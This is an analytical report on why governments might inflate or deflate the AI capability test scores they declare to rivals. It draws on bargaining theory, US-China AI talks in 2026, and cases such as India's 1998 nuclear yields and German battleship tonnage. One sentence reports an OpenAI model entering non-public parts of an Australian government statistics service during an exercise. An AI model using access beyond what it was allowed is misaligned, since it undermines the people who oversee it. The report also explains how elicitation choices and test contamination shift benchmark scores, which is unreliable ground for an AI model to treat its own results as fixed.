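# Why states might overstate or understate AI capability in the test results they declare

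## What a declared capability score is and why a state might misreport it

A declared capability score is a test result that one state gives another to show how capable its artificial intelligence (AI) systems are. Suppose that the United States and China agreed to tell each other, every six months, what percentage of tasks their best AI system solves on an agreed test of hacking skill. Beijing might overstate its score to suggest that American limits on chip sales have failed to hold China back, and to make Washington more careful in a crisis. It might instead understate its score to give Washington less reason to tighten those limits or speed up its own AI programme. Washington would face much the same choice, since it would like China to believe the American lead is too large to challenge, but would also like China not to race.

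If every state added ten points to its declared score, a state receiving the score could subtract ten and recover the actual one. If some states overstate and others understate, and the receiving state cannot tell which, subtracting ten may make the error worse. The direction in which states would misreport therefore matters about as much as whether they would misreport at all.

### How testers arrive at a score

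In a capability evaluation, testers give an AI system a series of tasks to measure what it can do. A benchmark is an evaluation that keeps the tasks and scoring rule fixed so that testers can compare systems. The resulting percentage depends as much on the testers' choices as on the model.

Testers choose which model to test, and a laboratory may have a stronger model than the one it sells. They also choose the tasks and the scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps. With a scaffold, a language model that could otherwise only return text can run a program, read the error message and try again. Testers set a computing budget, which limits how long the model may work and how many attempts it gets, and a scoring rule, which determines whether one success in ten attempts counts as a pass. Elicitation is the field's word for the effort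 testers put into getting a system's best performance, and it also includes the wording of the prompts and any extra training for the kind of task in question.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. The model solves each of 40 tasks on nine attempts out of ten, and each of another 30 on one attempt in five. Another 20 require running code, which the model can do only with a scaffold; with one, it solves each of them on half its attempts. It cannot solve the last 10. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the 30 tasks with p = 0.2, ten attempts raise that chance from 20% to about 89%. The expected scores are as follows.

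| Set-up | One attempt per task | Ten attempts, one success is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 42 | 67 |
| Scaffold that can run code | 52 | 87 |

All four cells describe the same model, so a government could declare either 42 or 87 without making anything up. Which column is more sensible depends on the use. Someone breaking into a network can try ten times and needs to succeed only once, so the right-hand column is more realistic for hacking. The left-hand column is more realistic for flying an aircraft.

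Missiles are easier to count than AI capability is to measure. The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had some odd counting rules, such as counting a heavy bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. But the two sides had written the rules down, and an inspector could go to a base and look. Counting with more effort did not raise a state's missile total, whereas an AI score comes from an experiment and will be low if the testers make little effort.

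### What counts as overstating or understating

In this report, a declared score is too high or too low relative to the score the system would reach in a full-effort test on held-out tasks. Full effort means using the best scaffold, prompts and budget that the developer knows how to supply within the agreed scoring rule. Held-out tasks are ones the developer has not seen and so cannot train for. Using them guards against inflated scores. If the ten hardest tasks in the example had leaked into the model's training data along with their solutions, the model might reproduce the answers and score 97 without being any better at hacking.

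Under the agreed rule of ten attempts, the full-effort score in the example is 87. A state that declares 97 overstates by ten points, and a state that declares 42 understates by 45. Shading means moving the declared score away from the full-effort score in either direction, whether by lying or by choosing a convenient way to test and report.

The score against which a declaration is checked is itself an estimate, and sometimes a rough one. A different hundred tasks would have given a somewhat different result. For a true rate of 87%, the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 100), or about 3.4 points, which puts the 95% range at roughly 80 to 94. A rival state that ran the same system on a fresh hundred tasks could not confidently call a gap of less than about nine points a misreport. With a thousand tasks, the threshold falls to about three. A state can therefore misreport its score slightly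 without being detected on any test of ordinary size, even when the rival can run the system itself.

Adding more tasks does not solve the other difficulty, which is that nobody knows when testers have made a full effort to draw out a model's capability. Honest testers may score a model at 87, and someone may later get 92 from it with a better scaffold. Measured against full effort, the first testers understated the model's capability without meaning to. Testers can also overstate capability by accident, because test questions circulate on the web and can end up in training data. The state receiving the score cannot tell from the number alone whether an error by its rival was due to deceit, carelessness or bad luck.

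### Why rivals cannot just tell each other

If governments exchanged scores, they would do it as a confidence-building measure, a step rivals take to reduce the risk that surprise or misunderstanding leads to war, without giving up any weapons. The standard example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Such notice is easy to give, and others can check it because troop movements that large are hard to hide. Other states can't check an AI score this way while the model stays inside a laboratory. Once a developer releases a model, a rival can test it directly, as US government testers have done with Chinese models, so declarations would matter most for systems that outsiders can't access.

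A state also has the most room to mislead others about those systems. The political scientist James Fearon described the general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They can fail to reach it because each has private information about its own strength and willingness to fight. They could share this information, but each has a reason to misrepresent it, because the side that looks stronger can expect better terms. Each also knows that the other has this reason, so an honest statement is little more credible than a bluff. Fearon noted that a state may also hide a strength if revealing it would leave the state more vulnerable.

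Fearon was writing about armies and resolve, but most of his argument also applies here. A government could hide the existence of an unreleased model, how hard its testers tried, and how much the training data overlapped with the test. Fearon assumes that a state knows its own strength, but a government may not know its own score, because companies build the systems and officials learn what the companies report or what their own testers find. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in talks between Washington and Beijing, both sides need institutions that can evaluate capabilities, define risk thresholds and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. Without such institutions, a government would pass a company's results on to its rival, and the company might already have distorted them.

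### Where the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not, at least in public, about capability scores. In May 2026 their leaders agreed to open intergovernmental talks, The Standard reported in *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The first session took place in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two sides agreed on a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports these agreements but gives little other detail.

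American accounts added little. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel, or what each side would tell the other. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), Stan quoted Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, as writing that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". None of these announcements mentions an exchange of test results.

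The closest approach came in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue with China to include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would not include the results themselves, but readers need the methods to interpret results, because a score of 67 means very little to someone who does not know whether the model had one attempt or ten. China may not have had the same plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the agreement did not list testing as a topic. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the round.

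It is unconfirmed whether that round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), edited by Xiong. Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue or a score.

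Events that same week suggest how sensitive a declared score would be. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. AsiaOne also reported that Bessent, back from Shenzhen, called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official declaring a score would have had reason to wonder whether a high one might lead to more restrictions.

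Misreporting may become a problem with incident notices before it does with scores. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise, as EconoTimes described in its coverage of the talks. A government that reported a similar incident through the new channel would reveal part of what its country's models can do, and it could exaggerate or downplay the incident.

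An exchange of scores could still grow out of the talks. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years. It might produce technical evaluation channels between expert bodies and narrow confidence-building measures, starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that.

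The subject is therefore partly about the future. There is no public record of scores that states have declared to each other, so the evidence has to come from related cases. These include the Cold War disputes over how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had, the ways AI developers and testers can change a score, and the conflicting measurements of Chinese models in 2025 and 2026.

Some expect states to overstate their AI capability, because a high score deters rivals, strengthens a bargaining position and brings prestige. Others expect states to understate it, because a low score calms rivals, helps a state escape limits and hides an advantage. A third view is that nobody can predict the direction, because a state can have both sets of reasons at once, and which set is stronger depends on circumstances that the receiving state may not be able to see.

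## The case that states will overstate

The simplest reason to expect states to inflate their AI scores is that the side that looks stronger can expect better terms, as Fearon argued about armies. His bargaining model lets us estimate how much looking stronger is worth.

### What an inflated score could win

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, each has a 0.5 chance of winning all of it, and each loses 10 by fighting, whether or not it wins. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each state. Each will therefore refuse any deal that gives it less than 40, so the first state can get at most 60. Any split that gives the first state between 40 and 60 is better for both than a fight, and Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

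Now suppose the first state declares an inflated hacking score. The second state concludes that the first could shut down much of its power grid in a war, and puts the first state's chance of winning at 0.7. It now expects only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from fighting, so it would give up as much as 80. It also assumes that the first state will refuse anything below 60. The range of settlements it thinks both sides would accept has moved to 60 to 80. If they settle in the middle, the first state gets 70 instead of 50 without improving its AI. In this model, the first state gains one unit of the disputed 100 for each percentage point that the second state adds to its estimate of the first state's chance of winning.

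The bluff can also fail. If the second state does not believe the score and the first still demands 70, the second will fight, because fighting is worth 40 to it and accepting would leave it with 30. The first state then gets an expected 40, when it could have had 50 by bargaining honestly. The bluff therefore gains 20 if it works and loses 10 if it fails, so it is worthwhile on average if the rival is more than one-third likely to believe it. This assumes that the first state has to go through with the fight. If it can back down and take 50, bluffing looks even better in this dispute, though it may put the state at a disadvantage in the next one.

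A state that believes its own inflated score is in more danger than one that knows the score is inflated. A government that relies on its companies' results could easily make this mistake. If the first state's leaders believe their chance of winning is 0.7, they will refuse anything below 60. A rival that knows the chance is 0.5 will offer at most 60. That leaves 60 as the only deal both would accept, and any further optimism would rule it out. The two states could then go to war although neither was bluffing.

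One of Fearon's results is a reason to doubt that overstatement works. He shows that if a state gives up nothing by making an announcement, a rational rival will generally make the same demand whatever it hears, because a weak state would announce the same thing as a strong one. His example is July 1914, when Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warnings were sincere, but the German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and discounted them.

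But a rival's scepticism does not remove the incentive to overstate. Suppose Washington assumes that every Chinese declaration is ten points too high. If Beijing honestly declares 87, Washington will read it as 77. Beijing then has to add ten points to be read correctly, and it will probably keep doing so even though nobody is fooled. Fearon also allows that announcements can matter when a state has to give something up to make them, or when states deal with each other often enough to build a reputation. Scores exchanged every six months might meet the second condition, though a reputation for accuracy would also give states a reason to be honest.

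### Deterrence, allies, customers and prestige

A state that only wants its rival to leave it alone can still gain from looking strong. Fearon says states may exaggerate to deter future challenges as well as to win concessions. With AI, the challenge might be a cyberattack, and a high hacking score suggests that the victim could respond with one of its own. The temptation is greatest for a state that knows it is behind, as the Soviet Union did when Nikita Khrushchev boasted about its missiles.

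Allies have to judge whether their protector will still be ahead in ten years. If Japan or Poland came to doubt the American lead, it might spend more on its own systems or become more cautious about opposing China. The United States would therefore have a reason to declare a comfortable lead even if China ignored the figure. China has few formal allies, but it is looking for partners. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation" (Jones, 2026, *China Bids for Global AI Leadership With Breakthrough Model, Third World Outreach*).

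Some of those partners are also customers. A week before the conference, China's foreign ministry said it uses open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, to lower costs for developing countries, according to People's Daily's *China will use AI conference to push inclusive, beneficial AI* (2026). A ministry in Nairobi choosing between an American and a Chinese model will probably look at the price first, but it will also want to know whether the cheaper one works well, and a high official score would help convince it.

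States may also overstate their AI capability to attract investment and talent. IANS's *US 'very substantially' leading China in AI* (2026) reports that on 2 September Donald Trump claimed a "very substantial" American lead and linked the country's technological expansion to a surge of investment he said was flowing in. Researchers who can choose where to work may prefer the country with the strongest systems. Companies also want to impress their own investors, which may lead them to inflate the results they give their government.

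Prestige is the hardest motive to measure, because a government may want it for its own sake or to impress its own citizens. For example, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (闫, 2026), published by Xinhua on 30 July, covered the full release of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The headline credited the achievement to China, though Moonshot AI, a private start-up in Beijing, built the model.

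Except for deterrence, these motives depend on the declaration becoming public. If two governments exchanged scores in confidence, customers and engineers would never see them. But secrecy might not make the declarations honest, because a government that had boasted in public would be reluctant to give its rival a lower figure that might leak.

### What officials have said about who leads

American officials already claim that their country leads in AI, and the president does so often. On 27 July, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China "substantially" (IANS, *US ahead of China in AI*, 2026). Less than a week earlier, Chow had reported that new Chinese models seemed to have cut the American lead from months to weeks (*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 2026). In August, Trump said the country was "way ahead" of China, which he ranked second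 (IANS, *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*, 2026). He made the most recent such claim on 4 December, when he also called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world (Russian news site Life.ru, *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, 2026).

Trump often cited America's lead in AI when arguing for a policy. On 13 September, a day after the head of the AI company Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down, a reporter asked Trump whether it should. He answered that America was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later, after meeting Xi, he gave the lead as his reason for not combining efforts with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Reuters, *Trump says he does not want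 to 'integrate' with China on AI*, 2026). An administration that argues this way would find it awkward to declare a score showing that the two countries were level.

Chinese officials have been more restrained. When a journalist asked about the AI race on 5 June, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that contest and rivalry should not dominate AI, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). State media boast more, but mostly about particular areas. Xinhua's *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026), a commentary of 29 August, claimed that most of the world's high-performance open-source language models are Chinese and that people had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times, but it did not claim that China's best model beats America's best.

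On 9 October, the state newspaper China Daily claimed only that China was catching up. Its article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, "the lowest on record", down from 15% earlier in the year. The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, an American research firm, which makes it more persuasive than a Chinese ministry's figure would have been. The article also quoted Chinese experts on their country's weaknesses in chips and demanding reasoning tasks, which a government set on looking as strong as possible would probably have left out.

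Companies make bolder claims about individual products. In July, Alibaba said that a preview of its Qwen3.8-Max model challenged the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). This was a company's advertisement, and Beijing had not declared anything. The scores that developers publish when they release a model are also company advertising rather than state declarations.

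These statements are fairly weak evidence of how states would declare scores. "By a lot" is not a number, so nobody can disprove it, and the strongest American models are in fact ahead of the strongest Chinese ones. The statements do suggest that an American government would find it politically easier to declare a high score than a low one, though they suggest this much less clearly for China.

### India and Pakistan in 1998

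The nuclear tests of May 1998 offer better evidence, because India and Pakistan announced performance figures that outsiders could check. India said that it had exploded three devices at once at its Pokhran site on 11 May and two small ones on 13 May. Pakistan responded with tests on 28 and 30 May, and claimed six devices. Both governments gave yields in kilotons (kt). One kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT. India's figures for 11 May were 43 kt for a thermonuclear device (a hydrogen bomb), 12 kt for a fission device and 0.2 kt for a third, or about 55 kt in total.

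Seismologists abroad calculated much lower yields than India and Pakistan had announced. Terry Wallace of the University of Arizona put the Pakistani tests at 9 to 12 kt and 4 to 6 kt, about a quarter of the official power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*, which implies that Pakistan had announced roughly 50 to 70 kt in total. Physics Today (1998) reported a separate estimate for India by scientists at American weapons laboratories. Brian Barker and colleagues published another in Science and concluded that India had set off three devices, not five, according to Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998).

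| Tests | Announced yield | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|
| India, 11 May | 55 kt | 10–15 kt (Wallace); 9–16 kt (Barker and colleagues); 15–25 kt (US weapons laboratories) |
| India, 13 May | under 1 kt | no seismic signal found |
| Pakistan, 28 and 30 May | roughly 50–70 kt | 13–18 kt (Wallace) |

An underground explosion sends pressure waves through the Earth. Seismologists convert the size of those waves, recorded at stations around the world, into a body-wave magnitude (mb), then estimate the yield Y from the formula mb = C1 + C2 log₁₀ Y. C2 is about 0.75 to 0.8, and C1 depends on the rock at the site, because some rock transmits more of a bomb's energy than other rock. Since the formula is logarithmic, an error of 0.2 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.8.

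In November 1998, five scientists from India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which developed the bombs, replied with a defence of a yield of about 58 kt. In *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran*, Sikka, Roy and colleagues (1998) argued that Wallace and Barker had started from magnitudes that were too low. The two large devices had exploded a kilometre apart on an east-west line, so their waves partly cancelled in most directions other than north and south. Correcting for this raised the average magnitude from between 5.0 and 5.2 to about 5.4. They also argued that the Americans had used the wrong C1 because they assumed rock like that at a Soviet test site.

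On the published numbers, India's value for C1 gives 58 kt for a magnitude of 5.4 but only about 31 kt for the uncorrected 5.2 that Wallace used. The wave correction therefore accounts for a factor of nearly two. The choice of rock accounts for the rest of the difference, from 31 kt down to Wallace's 10 to 15.

The Indian scientists estimated C1 for Pokhran from their country's 1974 test at the same site. Its magnitude was about 0.5 lower, which makes the 1998 explosions 4.45 times as powerful. They took the 1974 yield as 12 to 13 kt, which put the 1998 yield at 53 to 58 kt. But the 1974 yield is also disputed, and some independent analysts put it as low as 4 to 6 kt. If it was 5 kt, the same calculation gives about 22 kt for 1998, which is within the American laboratories' range.

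Sikka and colleagues also had a good precedent. American seismologists had once estimated some Soviet tests at 300 to 500 kt, well above the 150 kt limit the two countries had agreed on. They had misjudged the rock, and joint experiments later supported the Soviet figure of about 150 kt. A state can therefore appear to be cheating even when the result it declares is honest.

A later study by the Federation of American Scientists was closer to India's position but still put the thermonuclear device at about 30 kt, against the claimed 43, according to the Bharat Rakshak Monitor (2001). India probably did overstate, though perhaps by much less than Wallace thought. The hydrogen bomb may have partly failed, and Arms Control Wonk (2009) noted that early Chinese and American designs had failed too. Scientists whose device underperforms in front of the whole world have an obvious reason to prefer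 the calculation that gives the highest yield, so the overstatement may not have been a plain lie. Wallace said in remarks carried by Rediff that both governments had tested for political reasons, "so we have to be suspicious of what they say".

The nuclear yields that India and Pakistan announced give considerable support to the view that states will overstate. Both governments claimed more than most outside estimates supported, even though foreign seismologists could check the claims within months. Running an AI model in a laboratory produces no seismic waves for outsiders to record, so a government would have even less to fear from exaggerating its score. However, India and Pakistan had already chosen to show their strength by testing bombs and announcing the yields. An agreement to exchange AI scores would also bind governments that would rather keep quiet, and these two cases provide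 little evidence of what those governments would do.

### When the gain might outweigh the danger

The main objection to this view is that frightening a rival can backfire. Chow reported that when the strong Chinese models came out in July, Washington began debating whether to restrict such models at home and how tightly to guard its own. China at least had strong models, but a state that merely declared a high score could provoke the same reaction without having any.

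The bargaining example can include this drawback. Suppose the inflated score wins the first state an extra 20 in the current dispute, but the rival responds by building up its own AI until the first state's true chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.4. By then the rival has also learned not to trust the declarations, so later settlements match the true odds. The first state now gets 40 instead of 50 in each later dispute, and after two of them it has lost the 20 it gained. A rival that expects to fall behind might also attack early, and the first state could then lose far more.

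Overstating makes most sense for a government that cares more about the present dispute than about later ones, for example because it is weak and expects a crisis within months. It also makes more sense if its rival is already developing AI as fast as it can. If Washington intends to stay ahead whatever China does, as Trump's remarks suggest, a few extra points on a Chinese score may not speed up American development much.

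On a test of 100 tasks, a state could add five points to its score at little risk, since a gap that small is within the test's margin of error, but it would gain little from doing so.

Rapid progress may also make a bluff harder to catch. ABC News reported that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released stronger models. At that pace, if a government declares the score it expects from its next model, the claim may be true by the time anyone can check. The Soviet Union, by contrast, needed years to build the missiles it had claimed to have.

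The argument for overstating is weakest when a state wants something that its rival can withhold, as China wants advanced American chips.

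## The case that states will understate

A Chinese official who feared tighter limits on chip sales might well decide that 70 is a safer hacking score to declare than 87.

A state might understate its AI capability to avoid being punished with export controls or sabotage. It might also want to avoid alarming a rival into speeding up its own programme. It might be hiding that it has gone over a limit it agreed to. Or it might be keeping an ability secret so that it can use it by surprise in a war. The warships of the 1930s offer good evidence about limits, and the theory of surprise comes from political scientists who study how states bargain.

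### Keeping a rival calm

In the earlier example, two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Suppose AI really has raised the first state's chance of winning to 0.7, and the two expect three such disputes. If the first state declares an honest score, it can settle the first dispute for 70, the middle of the bargaining range. Its alarmed rival then builds up its own AI until the odds are even again, so the first state gets 50 from each of the next two settlements, for a total of 170.

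If the first state declares a low score instead, it gets only 50 in the first dispute. It can reveal its strength in the second and get 70. The rival then catches up, and the state gets 50 in the third, for the same total of 170.

Hiding a lead therefore doesn't help a state by itself, because the state can't bargain with a strength that its rival doesn't know about. Hiding it helps if the lead grows while the rival is relaxed. If the chance of winning has reached 0.8 by the second dispute, that settlement brings 80 and the total rises to 180. Hiding the lead also helps if the later disputes matter more than the first. A government might believe that both conditions hold for AI, especially if it expects AI systems to do much of the work of building their successors, which would make a few months of secrecy very valuable.

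China has a similar reason to be patient, since it needs chips to train later models. But a low score might also convince Washington that its chip restrictions are working and that it should keep them. Understating can help China avoid new restrictions, but probably won't get the existing ones lifted.

### Warships heavier than their declared tonnage

Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit the size of their warships. They measured size by displacement, which equals the weight of the ship. In July 1937, Britain and Germany agreed to limit battleships to 35,000 tons, to report their building programmes every year, and to give details of large ships four months before starting work on them.

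Germany understated the weight of its battleships. A navy memo of 18 February 1938, reproduced in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*, lists what each ship would weigh beside the figure the navy had given the British. Bismarck and Tirpitz would each weigh 41,700 tons, but the navy had declared 35,000.

| Ships | Declared tonnage | Actual or estimated tonnage | Excess over declared |
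|---|---|---|---|
| Scharnhorst and Gneisenau (Germany) | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| Bismarck and Tirpitz (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| Mogami class (Japan) | 8,500 | 14,000 (US estimate, 1942) | 65% |

The navy also falsified the draught, which is how deep a ship sits in the water. Heavier ships sit deeper, so the true draught would have cast doubt on the declared tonnage. For Bismarck, the navy declared 7.90 metres instead of the actual 8.69. For a larger class it was still planning, it considered declaring a 56,200-ton ship as 46,850, 45,000 or 43,000 tons, each with its own false draught.

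Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy, did not dispute the violation when he testified in 1946. According to the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, he said designers had added internal walls to make the ships harder to sink, which made them heavier. That may explain the extra weight, but not why the navy declared a lower figure. The agreement even let a country exceed the limit if its security required it, provided that it told the others.

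The 35,000-ton limit can't have been the only motive, because Scharnhorst was within it at its true weight. A low figure did use up less of Germany's total tonnage allowance, but Germany also wanted to avoid alarming its rivals. The memo advised against declaring more than Britain, Russia or Japan would probably publish, "in order that we may not be held responsible for a race in armaments".

Foreign navies eventually worked out the true weight. In August 1942, the US Division of Naval Intelligence published a figure of 41,500 tons for the Tirpitz in *Tirpitz*, within 1% of Germany's secret figure. Britain may have known earlier. The memo became public on 27 November 1945, when prosecutors read from it at Nuremberg, according to the transcript on PHDN, a French history website.

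The Japanese case is less clear. An American intelligence sheet of October 1942, *Mogami Class*, lists the Mogami cruisers' official displacement as 8,500 tons, beside an estimate of 14,000. By then Japan had replaced the cruisers' guns with heavier ones, so some of the extra weight was added after the naval treaties had lapsed. The estimate was probably also somewhat high.

German battleships are the best precedent for an understated AI score, because Germany gave its rival false tonnages under an agreement to exchange such figures. The case also suggests that a limit makes it easier to predict which way a state will misreport. If the United States and China agreed that inspectors must examine any system scoring above 80 on a hacking test, a state whose system scored 87 would want to declare 79, and neither state would have much reason to exaggerate a score to 90. The state receiving the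 declaration could be suspicious of any score just below the limit, since the 35,000 tons Germany declared was exactly the limit for its ships. But the two governments have not announced any limit on AI capability, so this motive doesn't yet apply to them.

### Staying below the threshold for sabotage

A state that declared a very high score might face sabotage as well as the loss of its chip supply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state close to a decisive lead in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project. They reason that a state that built and controlled a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate every other state. If it lost control of the superintelligence, it would endanger them all. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case.

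Rivals also have the means to attack a state's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks that begins with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly degrade the training process so that the model performs poorly. A rival could then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling systems or power supply, and finally bomb the building. Burying data centres would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear deterrence.

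*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the threat of sabotage alone could lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative AI development. It cites precedents for such sabotage, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. A country that feared sabotage could instead continue the development and declare a low score.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can expect an attack if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. A declared score could help create or prevent that belief. Suppose an attack would do 60 units of damage to the leading state, and its rival would attack with probability 0.4 after an honest high score and 0.1 after a falsely low one. The low score reduces the leader's expected damage by 0.3 × 60 = 18 units. But if the rival discovers the lie, it may assume the worst and attack with probability 0.7.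 With these invented numbers, the low score makes an attack less likely as long as the chance of discovery is below one half.

Discovery may be quite likely, since Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace chat program is enough to spy on most AI companies. They also think that the threat of sabotage encourages openness, because a rival that can inspect a data centre and see that it only runs consumer services has no reason to attack it. That is convincing for a state with nothing to hide, but a state close to a decisive lead would confirm its rival's fears by letting inspectors in. The threat therefore gives that state a reason to understate, even though it gives most others a reason to be honest.

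The danger to the leader could also change as AI improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects may become very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, which would leave rivals with only the threat of missile strikes. A rival might be more reluctant to launch missiles than to plant a computer virus, but the leader would lose more if its score provoked an attack.

### Looking weak before a fight

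Even if nobody is threatening to attack its data centres, a state may want to look weak because it expects to fight. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev studied this incentive in *Feigning Weakness* (2009). A strong state wants its rival to know its strength during bargaining, because it will get a better deal. If bargaining fails, it wants the rival to think it is weak, so that the rival prepares less for war. It has to choose how to act before it knows whether bargaining will succeed.

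In Slantchev's model, a challenger state demands a share of something, and a rival state either accepts or fights. Only the challenger knows whether it is strong or weak. If the rival decides to fight, it can first spend resources on preparing. To prepare for an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, it might disconnect its power grid's controls from the internet.

These invented numbers fit his conditions. The disputed thing is worth 100, war takes 5 from each side, and preparing takes another 15 from the rival. The challenger's chances of winning are as follows.

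| Challenger | Rival unprepared | Rival prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 60% |
| Weak | 30% | 20% |

Preparing costs the rival 15 and is worth 30 against a strong challenger but only 10 against a weak one. The rival will therefore prepare only if it thinks the challenger is more than 25% likely to be strong, because at 25% the expected benefit equals the cost (0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15).

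A strong challenger can demand 80. Only strong challengers demand that much, so the rival will prepare if it fights, and expects 40 − 5 − 15 = 20 from a war, the same as it would keep by accepting. The strong challenger can instead demand 50, as a weak one would. The rival then thinks the challenger is 25% likely to be strong, does not prepare, and expects 55 − 5 = 50 from a war, which is again what it would keep by accepting.

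The rival does equally well by fighting or accepting, so it may do either. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own), the rival rejects 64% of demands for 80 and 40% of demands for 50. The strong challenger then expects the same result from either demand.

| Demand | Chance of war | Value of war to the strong challenger | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
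| 80 | 64% | 60 − 5 = 55 | 0.64 × 55 + 0.36 × 80 = 64 |
| 50 | 40% | 90 − 5 = 85 | 0.40 × 85 + 0.60 × 50 = 64 |

The strong challenger gives up 30 by asking for only 50 if the rival accepts, but gains 30 if the rival fights. A weak challenger does not bluff by making the large demand, because it can expect only 38.4 from it, compared with 40 from the small one.

Strong challengers can't feign weakness every time, or the rival would start preparing against small demands too. They can do it just often enough that a rival facing a small demand sees a 25% chance that the challenger is strong. If the rival initially thinks the challenger is 40% likely to be strong, a strong challenger asks for 50 half the time. Slantchev's 2008 slides use an earlier version of the model, in which each state is unsure about the other. In a numerical example there, a strong challenger feigns weakness 30% of the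 time.

Slantchev finds that strong states feign weakness less often when surprise becomes more valuable, because their rivals prepare as a precaution. If preparing were worth 40 against a strong challenger instead of 30, the rival would prepare once it saw about a 17% chance that the challenger was strong. Strong states feign weakness more often when rivals must give up more to prepare. If the rival had to give up 20, it would wait until that chance passed 50%.

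For AI, the gain from understating depends largely on how much defence costs. If a state can protect its networks cheaply, it will probably do so whatever score its rival declares, so the rival gains little by understating. If protecting them means replacing old equipment in thousands of power stations and hospitals, the state might put the work off after seeing a low score. Slantchev's challenger also hides its strength by making a small demand rather than a false statement. A state would lose less by declaring a low score than by giving up 30 points of a settlement, so the other side might trust the score less.

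### China's entry into the Korean War

Slantchev's main case is from 1950. By late September, US-led United Nations forces had routed the North Korean army, and Washington was deciding whether to cross the 38th parallel and unify Korea. China objected, but mainly through propaganda and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. At one point it indicated that it could accept South Korean troops crossing the parallel, but not American ones. American officials looked for signs that China was preparing for war and found few.

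Even in late November, the American command in the Far East estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, facing more than 440,000 UN troops. China actually had over 300,000 there. They had marched along mountain roads and hidden under camouflage during the day. Units that had to move in daylight froze whenever an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot any man who kept moving. On 24 November, General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive, expecting his troops to be home by Christmas, but a mass Chinese counter-attack defeated it.

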